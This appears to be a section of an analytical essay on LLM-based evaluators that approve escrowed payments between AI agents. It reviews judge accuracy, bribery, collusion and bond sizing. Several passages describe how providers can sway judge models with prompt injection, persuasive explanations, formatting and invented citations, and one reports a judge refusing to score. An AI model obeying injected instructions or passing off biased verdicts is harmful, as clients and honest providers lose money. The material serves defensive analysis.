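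Running the same evaluator twice can also produce different scores. When Sun and colleagues repeated the first twelve requests, every local model gave the same result each time, but the hosted models matched their earlier results in only seven to twelve cases. Consistency does not guarantee quality, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) also notes. One of the local models in this test approved 79% of the bad answers.

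### Why the share of bad submissions matters

A client also pays for more bad work when providers submit more of it. Suppose providers submit 1,000 market reports and 100 of them are bad. An evaluator with the 9B model's error rates approves about 26 of the bad reports and 544 of the 900 good ones, so about 5% of the approved reports are bad. If 500 of the 1,000 are bad, the same evaluator approves about 132 bad reports and 302 good ones, so about 30% of the approved reports are bad.

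When only a tenth of submissions are bad, the evaluator rejects 430 reports, 356 of them good. If each report is priced at 100 USDC and fees are ignored, these rejections save clients about 7,400 USDC on bad reports but cost honest providers about 35,600. When half the submissions are bad, they save clients 36,800 USDC and cost honest providers 19,800. An evaluator this inaccurate is therefore worth using only in a market with a lot of bad work.

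Some honest providers would raise their prices. A provider that is paid for only 60% of its good reports has to charge about 166 USDC per report to average 100 USDC per good report. Others would leave, and if careless providers stayed, bad work would make up a larger share of submissions and therefore of approved reports.

For business reports, half may be a better estimate than a tenth. In tests by Arnal and colleagues, the best of six models, Anthropic's Fable 5, met the passing standard on 56.9% of tasks, and the weakest on 18.4%. The models had to answer without tools or files, so a provider agent that can search for data may do better.

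The error rates would also change in a real market. A third of the bad answers in the experiment had a human score of two, just below the cutoff. If most bad submissions were blank pages, even a small model would probably catch more of them. Sun and colleagues treat the helpfulness scores only as a working reference, because a contract would need its own acceptance terms and a way to settle doubtful cases between two and three. Most of their evaluators were small models, and the researchers turned off optional reasoning for several. Someone protecting 100 USDC could use a stronger model, let it reason for longer and have it check the report's sources.

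Newer models also struggle to reproduce HelpSteer2's ratings. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the exact human rating 54.6% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 46.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna 39.2%. Guessing the same level every time would have matched 60% of the ratings. On six of the seven datasets with graded scores, the language models rated the work lower on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unwritten rating conventions could explain this. The Qwen models may have rejected some good answers for the same reason. A contract with explicit terms could partly avoid this problem.

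### How well stronger models agree with people

In an early test on general chat, AI evaluators agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases. More recent studies cover work closer to what a client would pay an expert for, and in these, agreement varies a lot with the task. For example, one method for grading legal answers, listed in the survey of legal grading mentioned above, correlated with experts' judgements of correctness at 0.26 on one dataset and 0.70 on another.

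Models do fairly well on separate yes-or-no requirements. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, Qwen3.6-27B agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of items, averaged across three experts. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.589, where 1 would be perfect. The three newer models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched people's verdicts on 70 to 80% of the criteria for chatbots' health advice. Each company's more expensive model tended to repeat the cheaper one's mistakes, so using it did not solve the problem. Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of several evaluators can add.

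The verdict on a whole report depends on how the evaluator combines its judgments on the individual requirements. Suppose there are eight requirements and the evaluator judges each correctly 79% of the time, with independent errors. If it approves only reports that seem to meet all eight, a report that does meet all eight passes just 15% of the time. If it needs to find only five met, as under Arnal and colleagues' 60% rule, that report passes 93% of the time, but a report that meets only four passes 32% of the time.

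AI models agree with people less when the criteria are subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares how closely models agree with people to how closely people agree with each other. On a rubric with verifiable answers, agreement between models and people was 88% of the level between people. On two subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66%.

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but Sonnet refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. In an escrowed job, such a refusal would leave the provider waiting for a verdict until the deadline.

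Matching people is a modest standard when people disagree. In Arnal and colleagues' study, two experts in the relevant field graded every response. Their rankings of the models' responses correlated at only 0.34 to 0.43, so two experts would rank a given pair of responses in the same order roughly 67 to 72% of the time. They agreed most when they used the checklist. For a report near the threshold, the verdict would often depend on which expert the client picked, so part of an evaluator's apparent error rate is disagreement about what counts as good.

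Arnal and colleagues still conclude that human experts are the best judges of this kind of work and that automatic measures fall short. But the responses averaged about 7,500 words, and an expert took around 50 minutes to grade each one. The 5 USDC evaluator's fee on the bicycle report would not pay for that much of an expert's time.

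## How a provider can sway an honest evaluator

The provider writes the text that the evaluator reads, and is paid only if the evaluator approves it. For the market report, a payment of 94 USDC depends on how a language model responds to the provider's twenty pages. The provider can improve its chances by producing better figures or by writing the report so that the evaluator is more likely to accept weak ones.

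A provider can sway even an honest evaluator, meaning one that nobody has bribed and that applies the criteria as well as it can. The provider might hide instructions to the evaluator in the report, argue for its conclusions without adding evidence, or write in a style that language models tend to rate highly.

A provider loses little by trying to sway the evaluator, because ERC-8183 requires no deposit from it. If it submits filler and fails, it loses only its transaction fees and perhaps some reputation. A trick that works one time in twenty is worth an average of 4.70 USDC per attempt.

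### Instructions hidden in the report

An evaluator's model receives its instructions and the report as one long text, so it may follow a sentence in the report that reads like an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, someone deliberately places instructions in material that a model should only read. In an escrowed job, those instructions would tell the evaluator to approve. The hash does not prevent this, because the provider computes it from a file that already contains the instructions.

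Mao and colleagues call prompt injection the most direct threat to an agent's integrity, and consider it worse in finance because the resulting transactions can be irreversible. Injected instructions can arrive in messages from other agents, and an evaluator can't avoid this exposure because its job is to read other agents' output.

Text planted in one report could also affect an evaluator's verdicts on other providers' reports if the evaluator stores notes on past work and consults them later. Mao and colleagues recommend restricting which sources can write to an agent's memory. For an evaluator, the simplest such restriction is to start every job with an empty memory.

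In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or contractors. The buying agents read short texts in which the businesses describe themselves. The researchers compared an honest description with versions that claimed fake credentials, invented popularity or spread fear about competitors, and with versions that contained a weaker or stronger prompt injection. They measured the effect by counting how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

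The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the texts. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the manipulative business typically averaged fewer than one payment, although the mean was 1.6 for Gemini in the restaurant market under the stronger injection. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injection often sent every payment to the manipulative business. Sun and colleagues also cite an experiment in which injection changed the ranking in a shopping prototype built on AP2.

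These agents chose among competing sellers, whereas an evaluator decides whether one report is good enough, so the rates don't apply directly to evaluators. The attack texts also stayed the same because no agent in the simulation learned from earlier outcomes. A real provider could privately test drafts on the evaluator's model before submitting one. On the Virtuals network, a provider knows one model to try because Google Cloud has named it. Sonnet 4.5's resistance to a fixed set of texts is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a provider that keeps revising its drafts.

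### Arguments that add no evidence

Suppose a provider's report forecasts that sales will grow 40% a year, far more than its figures support. The provider can leave the forecast unchanged and add a fluent paragraph defending it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) warns that persuasive cues can bias LLM judges.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that read images as well as text. Each judge was given a picture, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-step scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. For each answer, the researchers varied only the explanation that came with it. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong. The table gives the share of those wrong answers that the judges rejected.

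| Judge | Answer alone | With a plain explanation | With a persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% | 26.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 39.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash, which Virtuals uses as a generalist evaluator, caught fewer wrong answers when they came with an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna caught more, but Luna was misled on another set of questions. Reading a chart is a different task from assessing a market report, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

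Explanations made the judges more lenient towards both right and wrong answers. On average, the judges rejected 23.3% of correct answers when these stood alone and about 12% when they came with an explanation. Cai and colleagues separate skill, *d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*), from strictness, *c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)], where *W* and *R* are the shares of wrong and right answers rejected and *z* converts a share into standard units on a normal curve. Explanations lowered strictness by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, while skill rose by no more than 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. In escrow, honest providers would face fewer false rejections and clients would pay for more bad work.

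A coherent case for the particular answer swayed the judges. The persuasive arguments drew on 41 techniques, but on average the more rhetorical ones misled the judges no more than the others. Empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. A coherent case also adds claims about the picture, some of them false, so the experiment tests more than wording. A client can't solve the problem by banning salesmanship, because any competent market report gives reasons for its conclusions. The effect was larger when the answer and explanation formed a single text, as they do in a report.

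Persuasive arguments could mislead judges even on questions they could usually answer correctly themselves. On a set of easy questions, judges answered 93.2% correctly by themselves and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive arguments lowered the rejection rate to 77%.

### Length, formatting and citations

A provider can also sway a model judge through formatting, without making an argument. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five older models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted version minus the share in which it preferred the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama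 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time.

Padding gave less consistent results. When Soumik expanded answers to nearly three times their length, Llama and both Gemini models tended to prefer the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. All five models usually preferred the longer answer when it was more complete. A provider that pads twelve pages to twenty might therefore gain with one evaluator and lose with another.

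Newer models resist some of these habits when one answer is clearly wrong. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired right answers with wrong ones that had some superficial advantage. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Advantage of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
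| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Confident wording, against a hesitant right answer | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |

Invented citations helped, but confident wording hardly did. Ordinary mistakes probably explain little of that difference, at least for Claude, because both tests drew their questions from the same collection. The formatting result is consistent with Soumik's if formatting matters mainly when the substance doesn't decide the verdict. In a subjective task, that could be true of many reports near the threshold.

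A fake citation can also backfire. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) covers nine biases. When a fabricated citation changed its judges' verdict, they moved away from the answer containing it 89% of the time, compared with 97% for emotional rewrites. Yin and colleagues had a model rewrite the whole wrong answer in a scholarly style, which may have been harder to spot than an inserted reference. It is unclear from these two results whether a particular fake citation would help a provider, but in both, citations were among the things most likely to change a verdict.

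The evidence that judges favour writing from their own model family is weaker. When Soumik had the models compare answers by Gemini and Claude, they did not consistently prefer their own family's answers. So a provider can't count on an advantage from using the same model as the evaluator.

In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between two answers. An evaluator that compares one report with a threshold may behave differently. A client's agent does choose between proposals when it picks a provider, and there timing can matter more than style. The buying agents in Bansal and colleagues' market accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time.

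*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remain highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it covers. When Yin and colleagues described the citation problem in the judges' instructions, the share of right choices rose to 90.6% for Claude, 82.8% for gpt-oss and 74.8% for Gemma. But warnings about formatting slightly lowered all three models' scores, so a client should test a warning before relying on it.

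### What it would take to rule out persuasion

Sun and colleagues call the way an agent receives messages persuasion-robust if two messages that state the same task-relevant facts always lead the agent to report the same judgement. Formally, let φ(*m*) be the task-relevant facts in a message *m*, and let β(*v*, *m*) be the judgement that an agent with private information *v* reports after reading it. Persuasion robustness requires that β(*v*, *m*) = β(*v*, *m′*) whenever φ(*m*) = φ(*m′*). If the agent's answers vary at random, each answer must have the same probability after either message.

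They also model what happens when this fails. The agent reports *v* + δ(*m*), where the message can shift the judgement by at most δ in either direction. If an evaluator's score shifts in the same way, persuasion can change the verdict only on work whose honest score is within δ of the threshold. In their HelpSteer2 experiment, a third of the inadequate answers were one point short of approval. If good wording added that point, an evaluator that otherwise agreed perfectly with people could still approve every answer in that third.

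Assuming a shift of only one point may be too optimistic. In the picture experiment, judges rated answers on a four-step scale. When a plausible explanation accompanied wrong answers they had previously called definitely incorrect, they accepted 36 to 39% of them, meaning they raised their rating by at least two steps.

Sun and colleagues give a sufficient condition for preventing such shifts, worked out for bids in a market. Before the interaction, the agent must commit to a deterministic decision rule that uses only its private value and an attested record of the message. Any two messages with the same facts must reduce to identical records. The agent must also have formed its private value before the message arrives and independently of it. Under these conditions, the message's wording cannot affect the decision.

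This could work for a bid on a standard good, where the agent decides what the good is worth to its owner, reads the price and delivery date from a verified record, and ignores the sales pitch. A market report is harder to evaluate because the client is buying the prose itself. Suppose two reports contain the same sales figures, but one connects them into a sound argument and the other scatters them across twenty pages. If only the figures count as facts, a persuasion-robust evaluator has to give both reports the same verdict, although the client would pay for only the first. If the quality of the argument also counts, someone has to judge it before it can go in the record, and whoever does that can be persuaded.

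The other requirements are also hard to meet. The evaluator can fix its criteria in advance, but it can't determine what this report is worth before reading it. Hosted models whose scores vary from run to run don't follow a deterministic rule. Meeting the condition also would not guarantee good verdicts, because an evaluator that approves everything is perfectly persuasion-robust.

### Keeping instructions and persuasion out

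A complete guarantee isn't possible for most prose, so an evaluator has to rely on partial defences. One is to separate instructions from data. The program passes the report to the model in a marked field, and the model treats everything in that field as material to assess. Sun and colleagues cite this approach as a source of design principles but do not test it on evaluators. Mao and colleagues recommend tagging messages with their origin and cleaning text that comes from other agents.

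Unlike marking the report, cleaning it can remove information. A filter that removes anything resembling an instruction might delete safety advice from a product manual, or the examples from a report on prompt injection. An attacker can also reword an injection until the filter misses it. In other agent systems, a developer can limit the damage by giving the model that reads untrusted text no control over money. This helps an evaluator less, because its score determines the payment and the attacker only needs to change the score. Separating the evaluator from the money also does nothing against persuasion, because the evaluator is supposed to read arguments for a forecast, even a bad one.

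A stricter defence is to extract the report's claims into fixed fields and have the evaluator score those without seeing the prose. For the bicycle report, the fields could hold the sales figures, market shares and forecasts that the acceptance criteria require. Numbers can't contain hidden instructions and leave very little room for rhetoric, but the evaluator also loses the argument, the caveats and any insight that the form's designer didn't anticipate. Sun and colleagues say a usable interface has to keep the information that matters to the decision and exclude the persuasion. That is much easier for the sales figures than for the argument behind the forecast.

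Strict format requirements can cause honest providers to fail even when the work is simple. Sun and colleagues had eight models each complete eight tasks that involved computing document hashes. The models got the correct result from the tools in all 64 attempts, but only 55 final answers met the required format. A more lenient program recovered the other nine.

If a model extracts the fields from the report, it reads the provider's prose and can fall for the same tricks, although a narrow question such as "how many units?" leaves less room for them. If the provider fills in the fields, it can no longer persuade the evaluator with words, but it can invent figures that don't match the report.

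### Checking claims and hiding names

Checking claims against outside sources makes inventing numbers riskier for the provider. The evaluator could open the cited statistics page and check the sales figure. This would also expose made-up citations, but that only helps if the result affects the verdict. Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review its verdicts in the 106 cases where it had preferred a wrong answer with invented citations, and the review corrected only 28. The model typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still described its verdict as unbiased. The warning given beforehand corrected 62. It would be safer for the program to reject a report automatically if a required source doesn't exist.

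Checking against outside sources favours claims that are already published. An evaluator that credits only what it can look up would ignore the provider's own interviews with bicycle dealers, even though they might be the most valuable part of the report. It also cannot look up whether a forecast is right. Each lookup takes time and money, and the money comes out of the 5 USDC fee.

A determined provider can adapt by citing a page it controls. The page could repeat the false figure and could also contain its own injection. Mao and colleagues warn that attackers can plant instructions in news and other data that agents consult. The parties could agree on a list of trusted sources beforehand, but this would exclude good sources they didn't think of.

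An evaluator can also work out its own answer before judging the provider's. Cai and colleagues tried this on ten judges exposed to persuasive arguments, and it raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13%. Instructing the judges to decide conservatively raised it by 25%. The effect varied by model, from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one version of Gemma to a loss of one point for one version of InternVL. To check a market report this way, an evaluator might have to repeat much of the provider's research.

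An evaluator can be swayed by a provider's name or reputation, a narrower problem that hiding the provider's identity deals with. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a "compassion fade" bias, in which a judge assesses identical content differently depending on whether it carries a well-known model's name or an anonymous label. In Bansal and colleagues' market, fake credentials and invented popularity also raised payments to manipulative businesses, particularly when GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B was the buyer. A program could remove names, awards and customer counts before the evaluator's model reads the report.

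If the provider's identity is hidden, the evaluator can't use its record, even when that record is relevant, as when a provider that has invented sources before deserves a closer check. The client can still consider reputation when it chooses whom to hire, which reduces this drawback. Anonymity is also hard to maintain if the provider wants to be recognised, because it can mention its past work in the text or write in a recognisable style. Removing the provider's name from the report doesn't make instructions hidden in it any less effective.

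### Testing whether a defence works

The way a defence is tested can make it look effective. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) re-examined their own simulation of agents negotiating hotel bookings. They had added one rule that blocked questions about the buyer's budget and other private information, and another that stopped sellers from forcing optional extras into the basic price. The rules seemed to increase the combined gain of buyers and sellers, but the agents under the rules had also used a different offer form and a different procedure for choosing. Zhu and Chang then gave both groups the same form and procedure.

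| Qwen2.5 model | Apparent gain from the rules | Gain with the same form and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3B | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14B | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Repeating the runs reduced the gains further. The largest model's four best cases had shown an average gain of 229. With three new runs per case and condition, the average was 37.6, and the uncertainty range included zero. Zhu and Chang conclude only that their experiment can't show whether these guardrails work, not that guardrails fail. Their models were small, and neither rule was a defence against injection.

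Someone testing an evaluator could easily make the same mistake by comparing a model that reads free prose with one that reads fixed fields, then crediting the fields with any improvement. The second version might also use a different threshold or a more lenient program to read the scores, and either could change who gets paid. A fair test would keep those parts the same, repeat each case, and let the attacker revise its text after seeing the defence.

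It would also count false approvals and false rejections separately. In the picture experiment, explanations cut the average rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose because it accepted more of the right answers. A client that tracked only accuracy would have thought this evaluator was improving, even though the client was paying for more bad work.

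## Bribery, collusion and what bonds can deter

An evaluator can recognize that a report is worthless and still approve it for a bribe. The provider of the bicycle report gets 94 USDC on approval and nothing on rejection, so it could submit a blank page, pay the evaluator 47 USDC and keep the other 47.

Mao and colleagues describe four ways to corrupt an evaluator. A provider can bribe it. An attacker can register many evaluators that look independent (Sybil identities), so that a job is likely to go to one of them. One owner can run both the provider and the evaluator. An attacker can also insert its own evaluator into a job when the system assigns one.

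There is little evidence that anyone colludes to drain escrows. In their survey, Mao and colleagues call such collusion "more speculative" than most of the attacks they cover, though they also count it among the threats that build up slowly and are hard to detect. For direct support, they cite only documents on Virtuals' protocol and ERC-8183. The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, because a job that ends in successful collusion looks like any other completed job.

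### The four attacks under ERC-8183

A provider can bribe an evaluator even if the contract has no flaws. The evaluator's address is public as soon as the client creates the job, so the provider knows whom to approach before it starts work. The two don't need to trust each other, because the provider could lock 40 USDC in a second escrow contract that pays the evaluator once the job's status changes to Completed. The reference code lets other contracts read that status.

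Sybil identities are less useful, because under ERC-8183 the client names the evaluator. They help an attacker only if the client picks from a directory in which the attacker owns most of the entries. They matter much more in a pool that draws evaluators at random. If every address has the same chance and an attacker owns ninety of a hundred, the attacker gets about nine jobs in ten. A pool can prevent this by weighting each address by its deposit. Sun and colleagues point out that Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, selects jurors this way, so splitting a deposit among many addresses doesn't raise their combined chance.

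An owner who runs both the provider and the evaluator doesn't need to bribe anyone, but the client still has to choose that evaluator. The provider could recommend it. In the discussion thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft, a provider asked the operator of a test network to create a new job with a particular evaluator, and the operator did. They were openly repeating a failed test, but an inexperienced client might grant the same request from a stranger. The client would then pay for filler, and the ledger would show a normal completed job. A participant in the thread observed that no event on the blockchain records the harm to the client for a reputation system to use.

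An attacker can substitute the evaluator only where a pool assigns evaluators, because under the core standard nobody can change the client's choice. An attacker that sees a pending assignment could get its own transaction processed first and change the result. Mao and colleagues recommend drawing evaluators with a verifiable random function, which produces a number that nobody can predict and anyone can check.

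### When the client and the evaluator collude

Mao and colleagues' scenarios mostly concern a dishonest provider, but a client can also cheat by reading the report, having the evaluator reject it, and keeping both the report and the 100 USDC. A client that is its own evaluator, as ERC-8183 allows, can do this without bribing anyone. Otherwise, a bribe of 20 USDC could be enough, because under the reference code the evaluator earns 5 USDC for an honest approval and nothing for a rejection. The evaluator would be 15 USDC better off, and the client would get a 100 USDC report for 20 USDC.

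The client may not need to offer a bribe. It chooses the evaluator for each job, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to side with the client in doubtful cases. The provider can protect itself by looking up the evaluator before starting work and turning down jobs where the evaluator is the client or an unfamiliar address, which might also belong to the client.

For objective tasks, a program can take this power away from the evaluator. In their document-hash test, Sun and colleagues first let an evaluator account decide freely. The escrow paid for all 12 incorrect submissions and only 8 of the 16 correct ones. When they switched to the contract that recomputes hashes and let the provider call it, the escrow paid for none of the incorrect submissions and all 16 correct ones. No program can recompute a market report, so the parties have to make honesty worth more to the evaluator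 than a bribe.

### The price of an evaluator without a bond

An evaluator that has deposited nothing risks only its future business. Sun and colleagues reason that if that business is worth *r*, a bribe of *r* is enough to compensate the evaluator for approving bad work. The size of the escrow doesn't matter. An evaluator with a new address has almost no business to lose, so it can be bribed for almost nothing whether the job is worth 100 USDC or 100,000.

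An established evaluator costs more to bribe, but not as much as its income suggests. Suppose a careful evaluator earns 3 USDC per report after costs and judges fifty reports a week for one client. Losing that client for a year would cost it 7,800 USDC, far more than any provider would pay to get one report approved. But if the client has only a 1% chance of discovering the bribe, the evaluator's expected loss is 78 USDC, so a provider could pay it 80 USDC and still gain 14 USDC.

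The prospect of future business also protects only the client. It discourages the evaluator from approving bad work, but not from rejecting good work, which the client may welcome.

### How large the bond has to be

A bond gives an evaluator something to lose even if it has no reputation. The evaluator deposits money before judging the work, and the system takes the deposit ("slashes" it) if the evaluator turns out to have dishonestly approved bad work. Sun and colleagues calculate how large the bond must be to make bribery unprofitable.

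Let *g* be what the attacker gains from a wrongful payment, *b* the bond of each evaluator, *t* the number of approvals needed to release the money, and *q* the probability that an evaluator loses its bond after a false approval. Each false approval then costs an evaluator at least *qb* on average, and the attacker has to compensate it for that. If the attacker owns the evaluator, it bears the loss itself. A wrongful payment needs at least *t* false approvals. If the attack succeeds with probability *P*, its expected cost is therefore at least *tqbP*, while its expected gain is *gP*. The attacker's profit is at most

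(*g* − *tqb*) × *P*

and this is negative when

*b* > *g* / (*tq*).

Sun and colleagues state the result for panels that need more than one approval, but the same reasoning applies to a single evaluator. If the provider stands to gain 1,000 USDC, one approval is enough, and one in five false approvals leads to a penalty, the bond must exceed 1,000 / (1 × 0.2) = 5,000 USDC. The table shows how the required bond changes with the chance of a penalty.

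| Chance of losing the bond | Bond for a single evaluator | Bond for each evaluator if three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 333 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 667 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 6,667 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 33,333 |

Requiring three approvals from a panel of five reduces each evaluator's bond but raises the total. All five have to post a bond before anyone knows how they will vote, so at a 20% chance of punishment the panel locks up about 8,300 USDC instead of 5,000.

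The result holds only under certain assumptions:

- Each evaluator puts up a separate bond for each job.
- A false approval carries the same minimum risk of losing the bond even if the other evaluators block the payment.
- None of the lost money finds its way back to the attacker.
- Honest evaluators reject bad work, and a false approval brings no extra fee.
- Evaluators care only about expected money, and anyone who promises a bribe can be held to it.
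- An attacker that wants its own evaluators in the draw has to fund their bonds beforehand.

The assumption about fees doesn't hold for the ERC-8183 reference code, which pays the evaluator only on approval. On a 1,000 USDC job with a 5% fee, an evaluator that honestly rejects the work forgoes the 50 USDC fee. The attacker can therefore offer a bribe that is 50 USDC smaller, so the bond must exceed (1,000 + 50) / 0.2 = 5,250 USDC.

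Sharing one bond among several jobs weakens it much more. Suppose an evaluator with a single bond of 5,000 USDC judges ten jobs at once, each with a provider that would gain 1,000 from a false approval. If the evaluator sells all ten verdicts, the providers gain 10,000 in total. The bond can be lost only once, so even if each false approval has an independent 20% chance of exposure, the evaluator's expected loss is about 4,460.

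Where the slashed money goes also affects how well the penalty deters. If the system shares it among everyone with a deposit in the pool, an attacker that owns 40% of the deposits gets 40% of its penalty back. If the system pays it to whoever reports the misconduct, the attacker can report itself and collect the money.

Even a very large bond can't stop a provider that fools the evaluator instead of paying it. Sun and colleagues show that raising the bond cannot push the cost of an attack above the cost of inducing a mistake. Suppose a hidden instruction costs 10 USDC to write and test, and one in twenty works, so a success costs 200 USDC on average. With a bond of 5,000 USDC and a 20% chance of punishment, bribery costs 1,000 USDC, so the provider would choose the hidden instruction. Raising the bond to 50,000 USDC would change neither that choice nor its cost.

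### Who decides that a verdict was false

The bond formula treats the chance of punishment, *q*, as a known number. In practice, *q* depends on whether someone re-examines the job, concludes that the verdict was false, and has the authority to take the bond. If a reviewer checks one job in five and always recognises a false approval, *q* is 20%. If the reviewer checks just as many jobs but recognises only one false approval in ten, *q* falls to 2%, and the bond for the 1,000 USDC job rises to 50,000 USDC.

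A false approval is easy to recognise when the deliverable is a blank page, but much harder when the report has real data and a weak forecast, because honest evaluators disagree about such reports too. An evaluator that took a bribe can say that it found the forecast convincing, and the reviewer cannot prove otherwise. So *q* could be fairly high for crude fraud and close to zero for a borderline report, and if *q* is zero, no bond is large enough to deter bribery. Sun and colleagues also warn that subjective tasks may not produce the evidence needed for a positive *q*.

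A test job in the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft illustrates this problem. A provider submitted a short statement that it had processed 4,200 records. The evaluator rejected the job because the provider's wallet, which was randomly generated and had no history, scored 58 out of 100 on a measure of trustworthiness. It did not assess the work. Demsys, the developer of the test network, said that an evaluator of output quality would have reached the opposite verdict, and that both approaches were legitimate. If so, neither verdict can justify taking a bond.

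Demsys responded by letting evaluators publish their method on the blockchain. This helps a little, because a reviewer can check whether an evaluator followed its own method. But an evaluator still has wide discretion if its stated method is to ask a language model for a score. The reviewer would need the exact model, settings and input to reproduce the score, and even then a hosted model might return a different one.

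The reviewer must also be independent. In another test job in the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft, the provider, ThoughtProof, later checked the evaluator's reasoning and found that the approval had been right. It did so openly, at the evaluator's invitation, and only test money was involved. But a provider that has just been paid should not decide whether its evaluator keeps a bond. If the network's operator decides instead, it becomes the real judge, while using a jury leaves open who would check the jury's decisions.

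Planted jobs can help find careless evaluators. A client could submit a report that it knows to be worthless and see whether the evaluator approves it. This doesn't catch bribery, because nobody offers a bribe on a planted job, and a corrupt evaluator that judges honestly when it isn't bribed would pass every test. To catch bribery, someone has to re-examine jobs in which a real provider had something to gain.

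### Paying the evaluator for proof

A client could reward evaluators for exposing bad work instead of punishing them for hiding it. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), which models a principal who hires a worker and a supervisor to watch the worker. Output depends on the worker's effort and on how favourable the conditions are, and the principal sees only the output. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions, which they can hide but can't forge, and otherwise learns nothing.

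When conditions are good, the worker wants the supervisor to hide the proof. The worker can then work less, blame the low output on bad conditions, and share the benefit with the supervisor. In Tirole's model, the principal does best by making such deals pointless. The principal must pay the supervisor at least as much for handing over the proof as the worker would pay to suppress it. The principal can also reduce what the worker gains when the supervisor reports nothing, which lowers the bribe the worker will pay.

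In an escrowed job, the proof might be that three of the sources in the provider's report don't exist. The provider would pay up to 94 USDC to keep the evaluator quiet, so the client would have to offer the evaluator at least 94 USDC for the proof. ERC-8183's reference code does the reverse. Splitting a large job into smaller ones corresponds to Tirole's other remedy, because it reduces what the provider can gain from each verdict.

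A reward can create a new kind of fraud if one owner runs both the provider and the evaluator. The provider submits a report with invented sources, the evaluator reports them, and the owner collects 94 USDC from the client for a report that took a minute to write. To prevent this, the reward would have to come from the provider's deposit, so that the owner would only be paying itself.

A participant in the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft described a small system called Idios, in which the worker locks collateral and the winner of a dispute receives both the collateral and the payment. The participant first said that disputes had become much rarer, then withdrew the claim because the system was too small to have a meaningful dispute rate. It is still plausible that collateral reduces disputes, since a worker with money at risk has a reason to decline jobs it can't do.

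But collateral also gives both parties more to gain from a false verdict. If the provider of the bicycle report had locked 50 USDC as collateral, it would pay up to 144 USDC for a false approval instead of 94. A client that received the collateral on top of its refund would gain 150 USDC from a false rejection instead of 100. A system that adds provider collateral may therefore need larger evaluator bonds.

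Tirole's remedy also depends on the supervisor being unable to forge evidence. An evaluator can't convincingly fake a report that a source is missing, because anyone can look the source up, but it can falsely claim that an analysis is shallow. If it earned 94 USDC for every such opinion, it would soon call a lot of analysis shallow, whether or not it was.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the firms they audited

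Private environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest, because the industrial plants whose pollution they measured chose and paid them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent teams repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

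Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants responded by reducing pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

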